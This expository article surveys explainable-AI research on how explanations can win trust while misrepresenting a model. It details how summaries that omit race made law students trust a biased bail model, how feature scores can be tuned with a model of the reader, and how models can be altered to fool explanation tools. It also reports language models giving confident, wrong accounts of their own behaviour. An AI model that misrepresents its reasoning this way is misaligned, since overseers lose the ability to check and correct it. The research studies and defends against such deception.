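# Explanations of AI models that win an audience's trust while misrepresenting the model

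## What it means to explain a model to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that develops ways to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. Much of the demand comes from courts, banks and hospitals, which use models to advise on decisions about people but often cannot understand those models by inspecting them. The person who receives an explanation, called the explainee, may be a judge, a loan applicant, a regulator or an engineer looking for a bug. The explainee uses the explanation to form a belief about the model and often to decide whether to rely on it. Developers can tailor an explanation to the explainee by choosing its length, its vocabulary or the facts it mentions. This can help the explainee understand the model, but it can also lead them to accept a model they would reject if they saw how it worked.

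A court might use a model to help decide bail. The model receives details such as the defendant's age, charge, past arrests, missed court dates, housing and race, and outputs "risky" or "not risky". The judge sees the inputs and the output but nothing in between, which makes the model a black box. The model may be too complex to follow, or its vendor may keep its workings secret. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, lists complexity and secrecy as separate obstacles, though they have the same effect on the judge.

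A post-hoc explanation describes the model's behaviour using a separate method, after the model has been built. One common form is the surrogate, a second model that imitates the black box and is simple enough to read. For bail, it might be a page of rules such as "if the defendant has missed a court date and has a prior arrest, then risky". Another is the feature attribution, which scores how far each input pushed the output for a single defendant towards or away from "risky": missed court dates +0.30, steady job −0.15, race 0.00. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, get such scores by fitting a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case. A judge reading that list will probably look hardest at the zero beside race, but can't tell from the list whether it is true.

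### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual grade for a surrogate is its fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, a study of whether explanations can lead law students to trust a biased bail model, define it through the expected disagreement between an explanation E and a black box B:

L(E,B) = the average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over cases x, weighted by p(x)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of case occurs in the data, and ℓ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. Fidelity is 1 − L(E,B). If the page of rules and the bail model give different outputs for 20 of 1,000 defendants, L is 0.02 and fidelity is 98%.

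Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. A faithful explanation of the bail model names the factors that really affect its output. Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, because an explanation that yields different answers from the model can hardly describe how the model reaches them. However, high fidelity does not establish faithfulness, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a very small example.

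Every case in the example has two features, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the population. The black box outputs 1 when x2 is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x1 is at least zero. Their outputs always match, so L is 0 and fidelity is perfect, but the explanation relies on a feature that the black box doesn't use. Suppose x2 is race, a protected feature (one that the law or the audience holds should not drive the decision), and x1 is an acceptable feature that goes with it. The explanation then reproduces every decision while hiding that each one was based on race.

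Real features rarely match this exactly, but the argument still holds, with some loss of fidelity, whenever a surrogate can reconstruct the forbidden feature from the others, as it can reconstruct race from zip code. The weakness of the fidelity score is that it averages over p(x), which covers only the kinds of case that occur. If x1 and x2 always match, the score doesn't reflect what the model would do with a defendant for whom they differ.

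Faithfulness has no comparably simple formula. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers tested for it in inconsistent ways and rarely stated their assumptions. One such assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is false for the two models in the two-feature example, unless the comparison includes cases that never occur in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and some input will expose the loss. That is sensible, but someone whose explanation omits only the model's use of race could use the same argument as an excuse.

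### The model or the reader

Fidelity and faithfulness both describe how an explanation relates to a model, regardless of who reads the explanation, so tests of them are audience-independent. The alternative is to judge an explanation by its effect on a particular explainee.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanation strategies. A descriptive strategy produces the most faithful explanation that a given format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some fidelity and often draws on the user's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought. Even cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it counts as persuasive. One reason to include such innocent simplifications is that pruning a tree for readability and pruning it to hide an embarrassing branch are the same operation,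 and only a comparison with the full tree can distinguish them. Herman also warns that users who misunderstand the task can rate an explanation highly because it matches their misunderstanding, even as it becomes less faithful to the model.

The quality that makes an explanation persuasive is usually called plausibility. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince someone of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right or the explanation is faithful, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a case close to the bail example, in which a judge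 sees a prediction of reoffending, reads a plausible explanation of it, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random nouns and verbs in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted nouns and verbs more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached any answer. A test of faithfulness must therefore be able to contradict the explanation using evidence from the model, a requirement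 that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates.

None of this makes the reader dispensable. A printout of every number inside a neural network is perfectly faithful and useless to a judge.

### Understanding and trust

An explanation can make people better at predicting a model's behavior, and it can make them more willing to rely on the model. Researchers call the ability to predict simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output on new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes the idea by saying that an explanation gives the reader a mental model h, which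 assigns each new input x′ either a predicted output or "cannot tell". A good explanation lets h predict outputs for inputs other than the original case, and the predictions it makes are correct.

The choice of test matters in the two-feature example. A judge who memorised that surrogate would correctly predict the black box's output for every real defendant, and so would pass a forward test while believing something false about the reason for the output. If an examiner asked what the model would output for one of those defendants with only the sign of x2 changed, the judge would wrongly answer "no change". A counterfactual test can therefore expose the misrepresentation, provided its designer thinks to alter the right feature.

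Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's outputs on film reviews and income records. They collected over 2,100 predictions, made before and after seeing explanations, from 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. They balanced the cases so that participants could not do well just by guessing the correct answer. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline near 71%. A method that compares each case with a similar known one added about 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. No other method showed a clear gain, but the margins of error were often around 9 points either way, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

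Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, which makes studies that ask people whether they feel they understand harder to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for instance, adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the gain in trust followed the gain in perceived understanding. These measures record what participants felt, not whether they could predict the model any better.

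Language models' explanations of their own behaviour have a mixed record of helping others predict it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and other language models to predict a model's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, and the model's own explanations improved the predictions of both groups. Among the language models acting as judges, accuracy rose by an average of about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models trained to explain their own odd behaviour made confident, specific claims about what would have changed it, and that these claims were often wrong. The claims helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate.

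An explanation can make people trust a model more without helping them predict it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices alongside an AI model. Participants saw no explanation, feature scores, or counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the house would have changed the estimate. People whose counterfactuals gave ranges of values left the decision to the AI more often than people with no explanation. Yet when the researchers asked participants to predict the AI's estimate for new houses, no group did significantly better than another. The extra reliance therefore did not come from being able to predict the model, though it was reasonable, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own than the AI did.

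Explanations that make people more willing to accept a model's answers do harm when the model is often wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when those were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested high-school graduates on science problems too hard for them to solve, with an AI that was right half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers accepted 57% of them, while those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 66%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", a stronger claim than their figures support. Acceptance of right answers rose from 61%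 to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones, calculated from the reported accuracy, rose by only three to five points. With 25 people in each group, the study is too small to settle whether the arguments were informative. Participants who saw arguments both for and against each answer accepted no more answers than the group without explanations, and judged them more accurately.

For Mueller and colleagues, persuading people to trust an AI is one goal of explanation, but it should happen only as a result of their understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) proposes starting from what the person should be able to do after the explanation. Social workers who use a risk score to screen reports of child maltreatment, for example, should be able to recognise cases where the score is less reliable.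 In one of the paper's sketches, workers guess the model's score and get immediate feedback. This view treats the person receiving the explanation as a learner, and there is a mathematical theory of teaching that fits it.

### Bayesian Teaching

In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) treat explanation as a teacher's problem of deciding what to show a learner to move their beliefs to a chosen point. They call their framework Bayesian Teaching.

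It starts from a target, Θ, the belief about the model that the explainer wants the learner to reach. Next comes a set Ω of candidate explanations. Each candidate x has a prior weight P(x), which can favour short explanations over long ones, for example. The learner model, P_L(Θ|x), predicts how strongly the explainee will believe the target after seeing x. From these the explainer computes the probability of choosing each candidate:

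P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) P(x′)

The sum runs over every candidate x′ in Ω. An explanation's probability is how firmly it would leave the learner believing the target, multiplied by its prior weight and divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The explainer can take the top candidate or draw one at random with these probabilities. Yang and colleagues see a case for drawing at random when the learner model may be wrong, because always taking the top candidate repeats the same mistake.

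In a made-up example, a learner considers two hypotheses about a bail model, "the model uses race" and "the model uses criminal record", and gives each a probability of 0.5. An explanation can name either race or the record. The learner expects it to name race with probability 0.9 if the model uses race, and with probability 0.2 if the model uses the record. If the explanation names race, the learner's belief in "uses race" becomes, by Bayes' rule, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. If it names the record, belief in "uses criminal record" becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89.

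| Explanation shown | Belief in "uses race" | Belief in "uses criminal record" |
|---|---|---|
| Names race | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Names the record | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The explainer compares the values in the target's column. Under the rule, with equal prior weights, an explainer whose target is "uses race" names race with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.11), or 0.88. If the target is "uses criminal record", the explainer names the record with probability 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.18), or 0.83.

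This calculation does not depend on what the bail model does. Suppose the model does use race and the vendor sets the target to "uses criminal record". The numbers are the same, the rule still favours naming the record, and the learner ends up 89% sure of something false. Yang and colleagues intend the target to be true, since they describe a successful explanation as one that brings the user's understanding closer to how the system works. But the people applying the rule have to ensure this, because the equation gives a result whether or not the target is true.

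The learner's starting point matters too. Someone who begins 90% sure that the model uses the record, and then sees an explanation naming race, raises their belief that it uses race only to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.33. Naming race is still the better choice for an explainer who wants to convey that the model uses race, but the learner still thinks the opposite is more likely. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the belief to 0.69. An explainer who wrongly assumed an even prior would have expected the first explanation to raise it to 0.82, and would have stopped there. An explanation naming the record takes this same learner from 90% to 99% sure that the model uses the record, so a false account is easily believed when it fits what the audience already expects.

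The 0.9 and the 0.2 also rest on the assumption that explanations mostly name what the model uses. A learner who thought any vendor would name the record, whatever the model did, would stay at 0.5 after seeing it named. So misleading explanations depend on an audience that believes explainers are mostly honest.

Yang and colleagues hold that every explanation method has a learner model, meaning a model of the person receiving the explanation, even if its designers never wrote one down. A tool that prints linear weights, for example, assumes a reader who can combine them. Tailoring an explanation means using the learner model to choose it. An inaccurate learner model produces confusing explanations, which is a problem in real applications. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) starts from a classifier that draws on roughly 100,000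 training images and selects four to show the explainee, choosing those likely to lead the learner model to the classifier's own answer. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) applies the method to a network that diagnoses pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The target in both papers is honest because it is the conclusion the classifier actually reached. However, the learner model is built from the same machinery as the classifier and works from only four examples, so experiments on radiologists are needed to find out whether they would draw the same conclusion from four pictures.

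### What a manipulator can change

Someone who wants the bail model to look better than it is can leave it unchanged and write a misleading explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this for their law students by fitting a surrogate in which race was not allowed to appear. Another method is to alter the model so that it behaves well whenever an explanation tool probes it. This can work against LIME and SHAP because they query the model with artificial variations of a case, many of which are off-distribution inputs, unlike any defendant the court will see. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, groups attacks by whether they manipulate the model or the data. Manipulating the data is less conspicuous. If the tool is given a sample of defendants for whom race happened to make little difference, its summary will contain little about race.

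A vendor can also mislead a court without tampering with anything. Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that one black box can have several high-fidelity explanations that look quite different from one another, so the vendor can produce several and show the court the most convenient one. If each explanation is accurate in what it covers, comparing the chosen one with the model will reveal nothing wrong.

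## Rule summaries built around what law students wanted to see

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to make law students trust a bail model that the students would reject if they saw its rules. To find out what the students thought such a model should use, they first showed 47 of them the 37 features in a set of court records. Sixteen of the students claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest claimed some familiarity. The records covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Race and gender topped the students' list of features to leave out, and past jailings and past failures to appear in court topped the list of features to use.

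Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jailings and failures to appear. The model is a short set of rules that anyone could read, which was a sensible choice because some students could judge the model itself and provide a baseline. Most of the students never saw the rules, so the model still served as a black box. It was right 83.28% of the time about whether defendants kept out of its training data would flee or commit a new crime.

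The model first splits defendants by race. It labels defendants who are not African American "risky" if they have a prior felony and an active criminal case, and "not risky" if they have no prior convictions. It labels African American defendants "risky" if they are men who don't pay rent, or if they neither live with a partner nor went to college. It labels them "not risky" if they are at least 35 and have children, or if they earn $70,000 or more. If no rule applies, the model labels the defendant "not risky".

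The summary designed to mislead never mentions race or gender. It labels defendants currently charged with a felony as risky if they have missed a court date and have at least one earlier arrest, and those currently charged with a misdemeanour as risky if they have several earlier arrests and have been in jail before. A careful magistrate might write similar rules, and the summary's output matched the model's for 98.2% of the defendants in the test data.

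The published rules are enough to find a defendant for whom the summary and the model differ. One example is a childless 25-year-old man who lives with his parents, pays no rent, earns little, and faces a misdemeanour charge with no record of any kind. The summary outputs "not risky" for him, but the model outputs "risky" if he is Black and "not risky" if he is white.

### How the summary avoids race

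Lakkaraju and Bastani made the summary by adapting MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a tool meant to tailor explanations honestly to their users. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, which summarises a black box as two levels of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke, and inner rules describe what the black box outputs for that group. Users can choose the features for the outer conditions. In a small test with a model that diagnoses depression, people reading a standard MUSE summary answered 94.5% of questions correctly and took about 160 seconds per question. Eleven people whose summaries used outer conditions matched to the question got 98.3% right in about half the time. But Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the rules in the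 summary, not the model's outputs, so people reading a summary that misdescribed the model could have scored just as well.

MUSE begins by collecting candidate conditions, such as "aged 50 or over and has children", that hold for a reasonable share of the cases. It then searches for a set of rules R, built from those candidates, with the highest value of

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

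Each f rewards a good property, and each λ is its weight. The first four terms reward few conditions per rule, little repetition of features between the two levels, little overlap between rules, and wide coverage of the cases. The fifth rewards agreement with the black box. The user also limits the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best set would take too long, so MUSE improves a set step by step, deleting or swapping rules as long as the total rises enough.

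Lakkaraju and Bastani deleted every candidate condition that mentions a protected feature, so no rule about race or gender could enter the summary. They also added a sixth term, λ₆f₆(R), in which f₆ counts how many of the desired features appear in at least one rule. The search still rewards agreement with the black box, so it returns rules that reproduce the model's decisions as closely as possible without mentioning race. The sixth term rewards mentioning a desired feature whether or not the rule matters, so a rule about past jailings that applies to very few defendants raises the score as much as one that applies to half of them.

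Anyone who can run defendants' data through the model and record the outputs can build such a summary without access to the model's internal workings.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation E of a black box B misleading when O(E) ≠ O*(B). Here O(E) is 1 if a person who sees E trusts B and 0 if they don't, and O*(B) is the correct verdict, 1 if B is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't. They measured O*(B) by showing students the model's real rules, so the "correct" verdict is the one this audience reaches when it sees those rules. An audience that doesn't object to the use of gender, for example, might not be misled by the same summary.

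They also needed a learner model to predict the students' verdicts before running the study, and they used a crude one. It predicts that a person will trust the black box if the explanation names the desired features, omits the protected ones, and disagrees with the black box in at most a tolerable share of cases, ε_+. They call an explanation "potentially misleading" when the learner model predicts a different verdict for someone who sees the explanation than for someone who sees the black box itself.

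Their proof that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people uses the two-feature example from the previous section, in which x1 and x2 are always equal. Here x1 is a desired feature and x2 is a protected one. The learner model therefore predicts that people will reject the black box, which uses x2, but will trust it after seeing the explanation, which uses only x1.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) point out in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* that the two rules stop matching when the correlation between the two features breaks down. If both features follow bell curves centred on zero (the cut-off in both rules) and have correlation ρ, the rules agree in a share of cases equal to 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

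| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Fidelity of the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

At zero correlation, the explanation does no better than a coin toss. Fidelity drops steeply near the top of the table, where even a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call very strong, lowers it by 14 points. A summary that reaches 98.2% on real defendants is therefore unlikely to depend on one loose stand-in for race. Perhaps several features together reconstruct race well, which is the account Lakkaraju and Bastani favour. But the summary could also score this high if race rarely changes the model's output. If changing a defendant's race would alter the output for only 15 people in 1,000, a summary could drop race, match the model on the other 985, and need no stand-in. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how well the remaining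 features predict race, or how many outputs depend on it, so readers can't tell from their figures which account is right.

In the same example, the summary could instead list race when the model uses criminal record. Its fidelity would still be perfect, but the audience would reject the model for something it doesn't do.

### When a misleading summary must exist

Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Under their learner model, a misleading summary of an untrustworthy black box exists whenever

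L(E,B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε_+

Here E is the best summary of the black box with no features barred, and L(E,B) is its error. The restriction error, ε_R, is how often the black box disagrees with the permitted model, meaning the best model that respects the students' lists. The term ε_A is the extra error from barring protected features when summarising the permitted model. The audience's tolerance is ε_+.

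Suppose the free summary disagrees with the black box on 10 defendants in 1,000, the permitted model disagrees with the black box on 15, and barring race and gender from a summary of the permitted model adds 5 disagreements. The left side is then 1% + 2 × 1.5% + 0.5%, or 4.5%. If the audience accepts a summary that is wrong about 5% of defendants, a misleading one exists.

The restriction error counts twice because the proof goes from the black box to the permitted model and back. The free summary differs from the black box on 10 defendants, and the black box differs from the permitted model on 15, so the free summary differs from the permitted model on at most 25. The best summary of the permitted model therefore differs from it on no more than 25, and the best one without race or gender on no more than 30. Returning to the black box adds up to 15 again, for a maximum of 45 in 1,000. (The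 paper prints the subtraction that defines ε_A the wrong way round, but the bound holds once it is corrected.)

If the permitted model disagreed with the black box on 30 defendants, the left side would be 7.5%. The theorem would then not guarantee a misleading summary, though one might still exist. In general, the better the acceptable features can reproduce the model's decisions, the easier it is to hide that the model uses race.

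The court would be deploying the original model, so the man of 25 described above would still get an output that depends on his race. A vendor might reply that leaving race out of the explanation hides very little if acceptable features reproduce nearly every decision. This is partly right, since a model built only on those features would give nearly the same results, including any that are unfair to Black defendants.

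### What the students decided

Lakkaraju and Bastani also made a summary that names both the protected and the desired features, and another that names neither. Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the three summaries, assigned at random and shown with its fidelity. They then said, yes or no, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The table gives the share who said yes, with the fidelity of what they saw in brackets.

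| | Past jailings and failures to appear left out | Past jailings and failures to appear named |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender named | 9.1% (the model itself, 100%) | 10% (98.9%) |
| Race and gender left out | 70% (97.3%) | 88% (98.2%) |

Leaving out race and gender raised trust by 61 points when the desired features were also missing and by 78 points when they were present. Naming the desired features raised trust by 1 point when race and gender were visible and by 18 points when they were hidden. Most of the increase in trust therefore came from omitting race and gender, and students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

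The fidelity scores would have given a court little warning. The summary that includes race scored highest, but it matched the model on only 7 more defendants per 1,000 than the misleading summary, which won 88% trust. High scores may also be easy to get, because both the model and the misleading summary output "not risky" when no rule applies. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report what share of defendants the model labels risky. If it were 3%, a summary that called everyone "not risky" would score 97%.

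The model was also easy to imitate, because Lakkaraju and Bastani built it in the same two-level format as the summaries. In their 2020 experiments on similar bail records, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that a MUSE summary of a neural network matched the network for only 75% of defendants, and for 59% of defendants from another state. A vendor disguising a neural network might therefore have to show the court a much lower fidelity score. Nobody in the law student study saw a summary with fidelity below 97%, so the study can't show how low the score could fall before students stopped trusting the model.

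### How much 41 answers can show

The percentages fit groups in which 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 students said yes, for a total of 40 people, one fewer than the paper reports. Lakkaraju and Bastani's 2019 preprint and the version published in 2020 both state that the misleading summary made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, and later work such as *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the figure. Dividing 88 by 9.1 gives 9.7, while dividing 8/9 by 1/11 gives 9.8, so rounding probably explains the difference. The ratio is a poor way to report the result because its denominator depends on a single student. If two of the 11 students who read the model's rules had trusted it, the ratio would have been 4.9.

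The main effect holds despite the small groups. With those group sizes, a 95% confidence interval for trust runs from about 52% to nearly 100% after the misleading summary, and from near zero to 41% after seeing the model. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The gap between 70% and 88% amounts to only one or two people, and chance would produce one at least that large more than half the time, so the claim that naming the desired features helps is a guess.

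The design may have made the students more sensitive to race than other readers would be. They had already marked which features on a list a bail model should leave out, so they started the main study with race and gender in mind. The summary was also tailored to the people who judged it, whereas a vendor would have to predict the views of a judge who had not filled in a survey. Law students may differ from judges in other ways too, though it's hard to say in which direction. A judge has seen many more defendants but may have less time to read the rules.

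A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish a student who was confident in the model from one who thought it was probably fine, and no one had to act on their answer. Every group received a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most students who saw no mention of race still trusted the model. Without a group that wasn't warned, we can't tell whether the warning lowered trust.

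### Other audiences and other biased models

More recent experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to law students. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 online participants candidates' profiles and the predictions of a model that predicts every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was all true, but none of it revealed how the model works. Predicting a pass for everybody would score 94.8%, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

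People who saw all of the additions agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also reported more trust than those who saw none. Only three of the 83 identified even part of what the model used. The additions raised ratings of racial fairness, but Correll and colleagues found no reliable difference in ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

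Race appeared in these profiles as one line among many, but people still went along with the model. The law students who rejected the bail model had read a rule that showed race leading to different treatment. A protected feature may put readers off only when the explanation shows how the model uses it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) supports this reading. It found that people who better understood a visual explanation of a biased model trusted the model less, and that their perception of its bias helped explain the link.

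Omitting the protected feature can also reassure people when the explanation is honest. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. One version used gender, while another used the applicant's university and penalized applicants who had attended a women's college. Feature attributions helped participants notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, the attributions made participants more likely to accept the biased predictions.

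Telling participants that the model was biased, and how closely each university was associated with gender, made them more aware of the unfairness, and they predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. A court could similarly ask how well the features named in a bail summary predict race. That would be useful even if the summary were faithful, because a model that relies on stand-ins for race can treat Black defendants as badly as one that uses race directly.

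### Shifting the data and questioning the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani propose explanations that capture what causes a model's outputs, because merely correlated features make their trick possible. A method Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2020 goes some way towards this. Ordinary fidelity measures how closely a summary matches the black box on the data as it stands. Their method looks for the summary with the smallest worst-case error across many small shifts in the data, including shifts to a single feature.

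In the two-feature example, adding 1 to every value of x2 and leaving x1 unchanged changes the black box's output for about 34% of cases and the explanation's for none, so fidelity falls from 100% to 66%. If an explanation's error stayed below ε under all such shifts, its response to a change in any one feature would differ from the black box's by at most 2ε on average. On the bail records, the best rule summaries built to stay accurate under such shifts matched the neural network for 82% of defendants, and for 77% of those from the other state. The method helps an explainer who wants to be accurate, but a vendor who wants to hide the model's use of race won't choose it, so the court would have to shift the data and compare the outputs itself.

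The other remedy Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest is to let people question the model, which MUSE already allows. A judge can ask how the model treats defendants of different races, and MUSE will return a summary whose outer conditions mention only race. The six students left over from the main study explored the bail model this way, and one (16.7%) trusted it. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that this share is close to the 9.1% among students who read the model's own rules.

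Six people are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 64%, so querying may have brought trust down to the level of those who saw the model, or left more than half of such users trusting it. The test also favoured querying, because the six had taken part in the survey that identified race and gender as features to leave out, so they had reason to ask about them. The model was also a set of MUSE-style rules split by race, so a question about race could return something very close to the model itself. A neural network would be harder to recover. Querying also depends on who runs the tool, since a vendor could delete race from the candidate conditions before the judge asks anything.

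## Feature scores computed from a model of the reader's decisions

Lakkaraju and Bastani used a survey and a handwritten rule to predict whether law students would trust a bail model. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead used a neural network to predict what a person will decide after seeing a case, an AI's recommendation and a set of feature scores. A search then adjusts the scores until the network predicts the decision the manipulator wants. In Bayesian Teaching terms, the network is a learner model, though the target is a decision about the case rather than a belief about the AI.

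The manipulator needs only recommendations from the AI itself. A company that only supplies the screen on which loan officers read a model's output could therefore show them misleading feature scores without the model's developer knowing.

### Searching for persuasive scores

Each case is a list of features, x. The AI's recommendation, y_m, is 1 or −1, which might stand for "earns over $50,000" and "doesn't". The scores, e, include one number per feature and would normally come from LIME or SHAP. Li and Yin's predictor, H, is a two-layer network that estimates the person's own decision, y_h:

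y_h = H(x, y_m, e, x∘e)

The last input is each feature multiplied by its score, so the network can learn how a large score draws attention to the feature beside it. Li and Yin trained H on records of real decisions, adjusting its weights to maximize the probability of the choices people had made.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the scores change. The manipulator picks a target decision ŷ and looks for new scores e′ that make this quantity small:

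−log P(ŷ | x, y_m, e′)

P is the network's probability that the person will make the target decision. The procedure works out how a small change in each score would affect P, moves all the scores slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this up to 100 times. It stops early if the quantity being minimized drops below 0.1, which corresponds to a P of about 90%. Li and Yin ran each search five times, starting from random scores between −1 and 1, and averaged the results.

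The one condition tying the new scores to the AI is that their sum must have the same sign as its recommendation, so scores shown beside "over $50,000" must add up to a positive number. In the made-up example below, the AI recommends "over $50,000" for a woman, and the manipulator wants the reader to decide that she earns less.

| Feature | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.30 | +0.05 |
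| Occupation | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Hours per week | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Marital status | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Work type | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Gender | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Sum | +0.80 | +0.05 |
| Predicted chance that the reader decides she earns less | 20% | 70% |

Both columns support "over $50,000", as the condition requires. But in the altered column, the support comes from her age and marriage, while her occupation and hours count against it. A reader who finds those reasons unconvincing will probably overrule the AI.

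The reader learns nothing new from the sign of the sum, because the recommendation is already on the screen. The search starts from random numbers, so the finished scores do not depend on LIME, SHAP or how the AI weighs education.

Even the condition on the sum may not have held in every case. Li and Yin define the penalty for breaking it as either 0 or 1, which gives this kind of search no slope to follow. Across their tasks, the correlation between the sum of the scores and the AI's recommendation ranged from 0.38 to 0.73 for the scores they altered to produce unfair decisions, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP and 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME. A correlation of 0.38 suggests that some sums pointed to the opposite recommendation, but a reader who added up LIME's scores would have found a similar mismatch.

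### Four tasks and their predictors

Each of Li and Yin's participants worked on one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Participants judged five practice cases without the AI's help, then 15 cases with it. Li and Yin recruited everyone online in the United States, and used different people to train the predictors and to test the altered scores.

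| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
| People whose decisions trained the predictor | 78 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Accuracy of the predictor | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Tested with SHAP scores | 86 | 89 | 60 | 88 |
| Tested with LIME scores | 65 | 71 | 59 | 85 |
| Tested with scores altered to cause unfairness | 82 | 92 | 71 | 65 |
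| Tested with scores altered to improve decisions | 77 | 84 | 69 | 46 |

These training sets are small. In the toxic text task, 42 people made 15 decisions each, for a total of 630 examples. For some training participants, Li and Yin randomly hid or enlarged scores, which gave the network examples of how people react to unusual scores.

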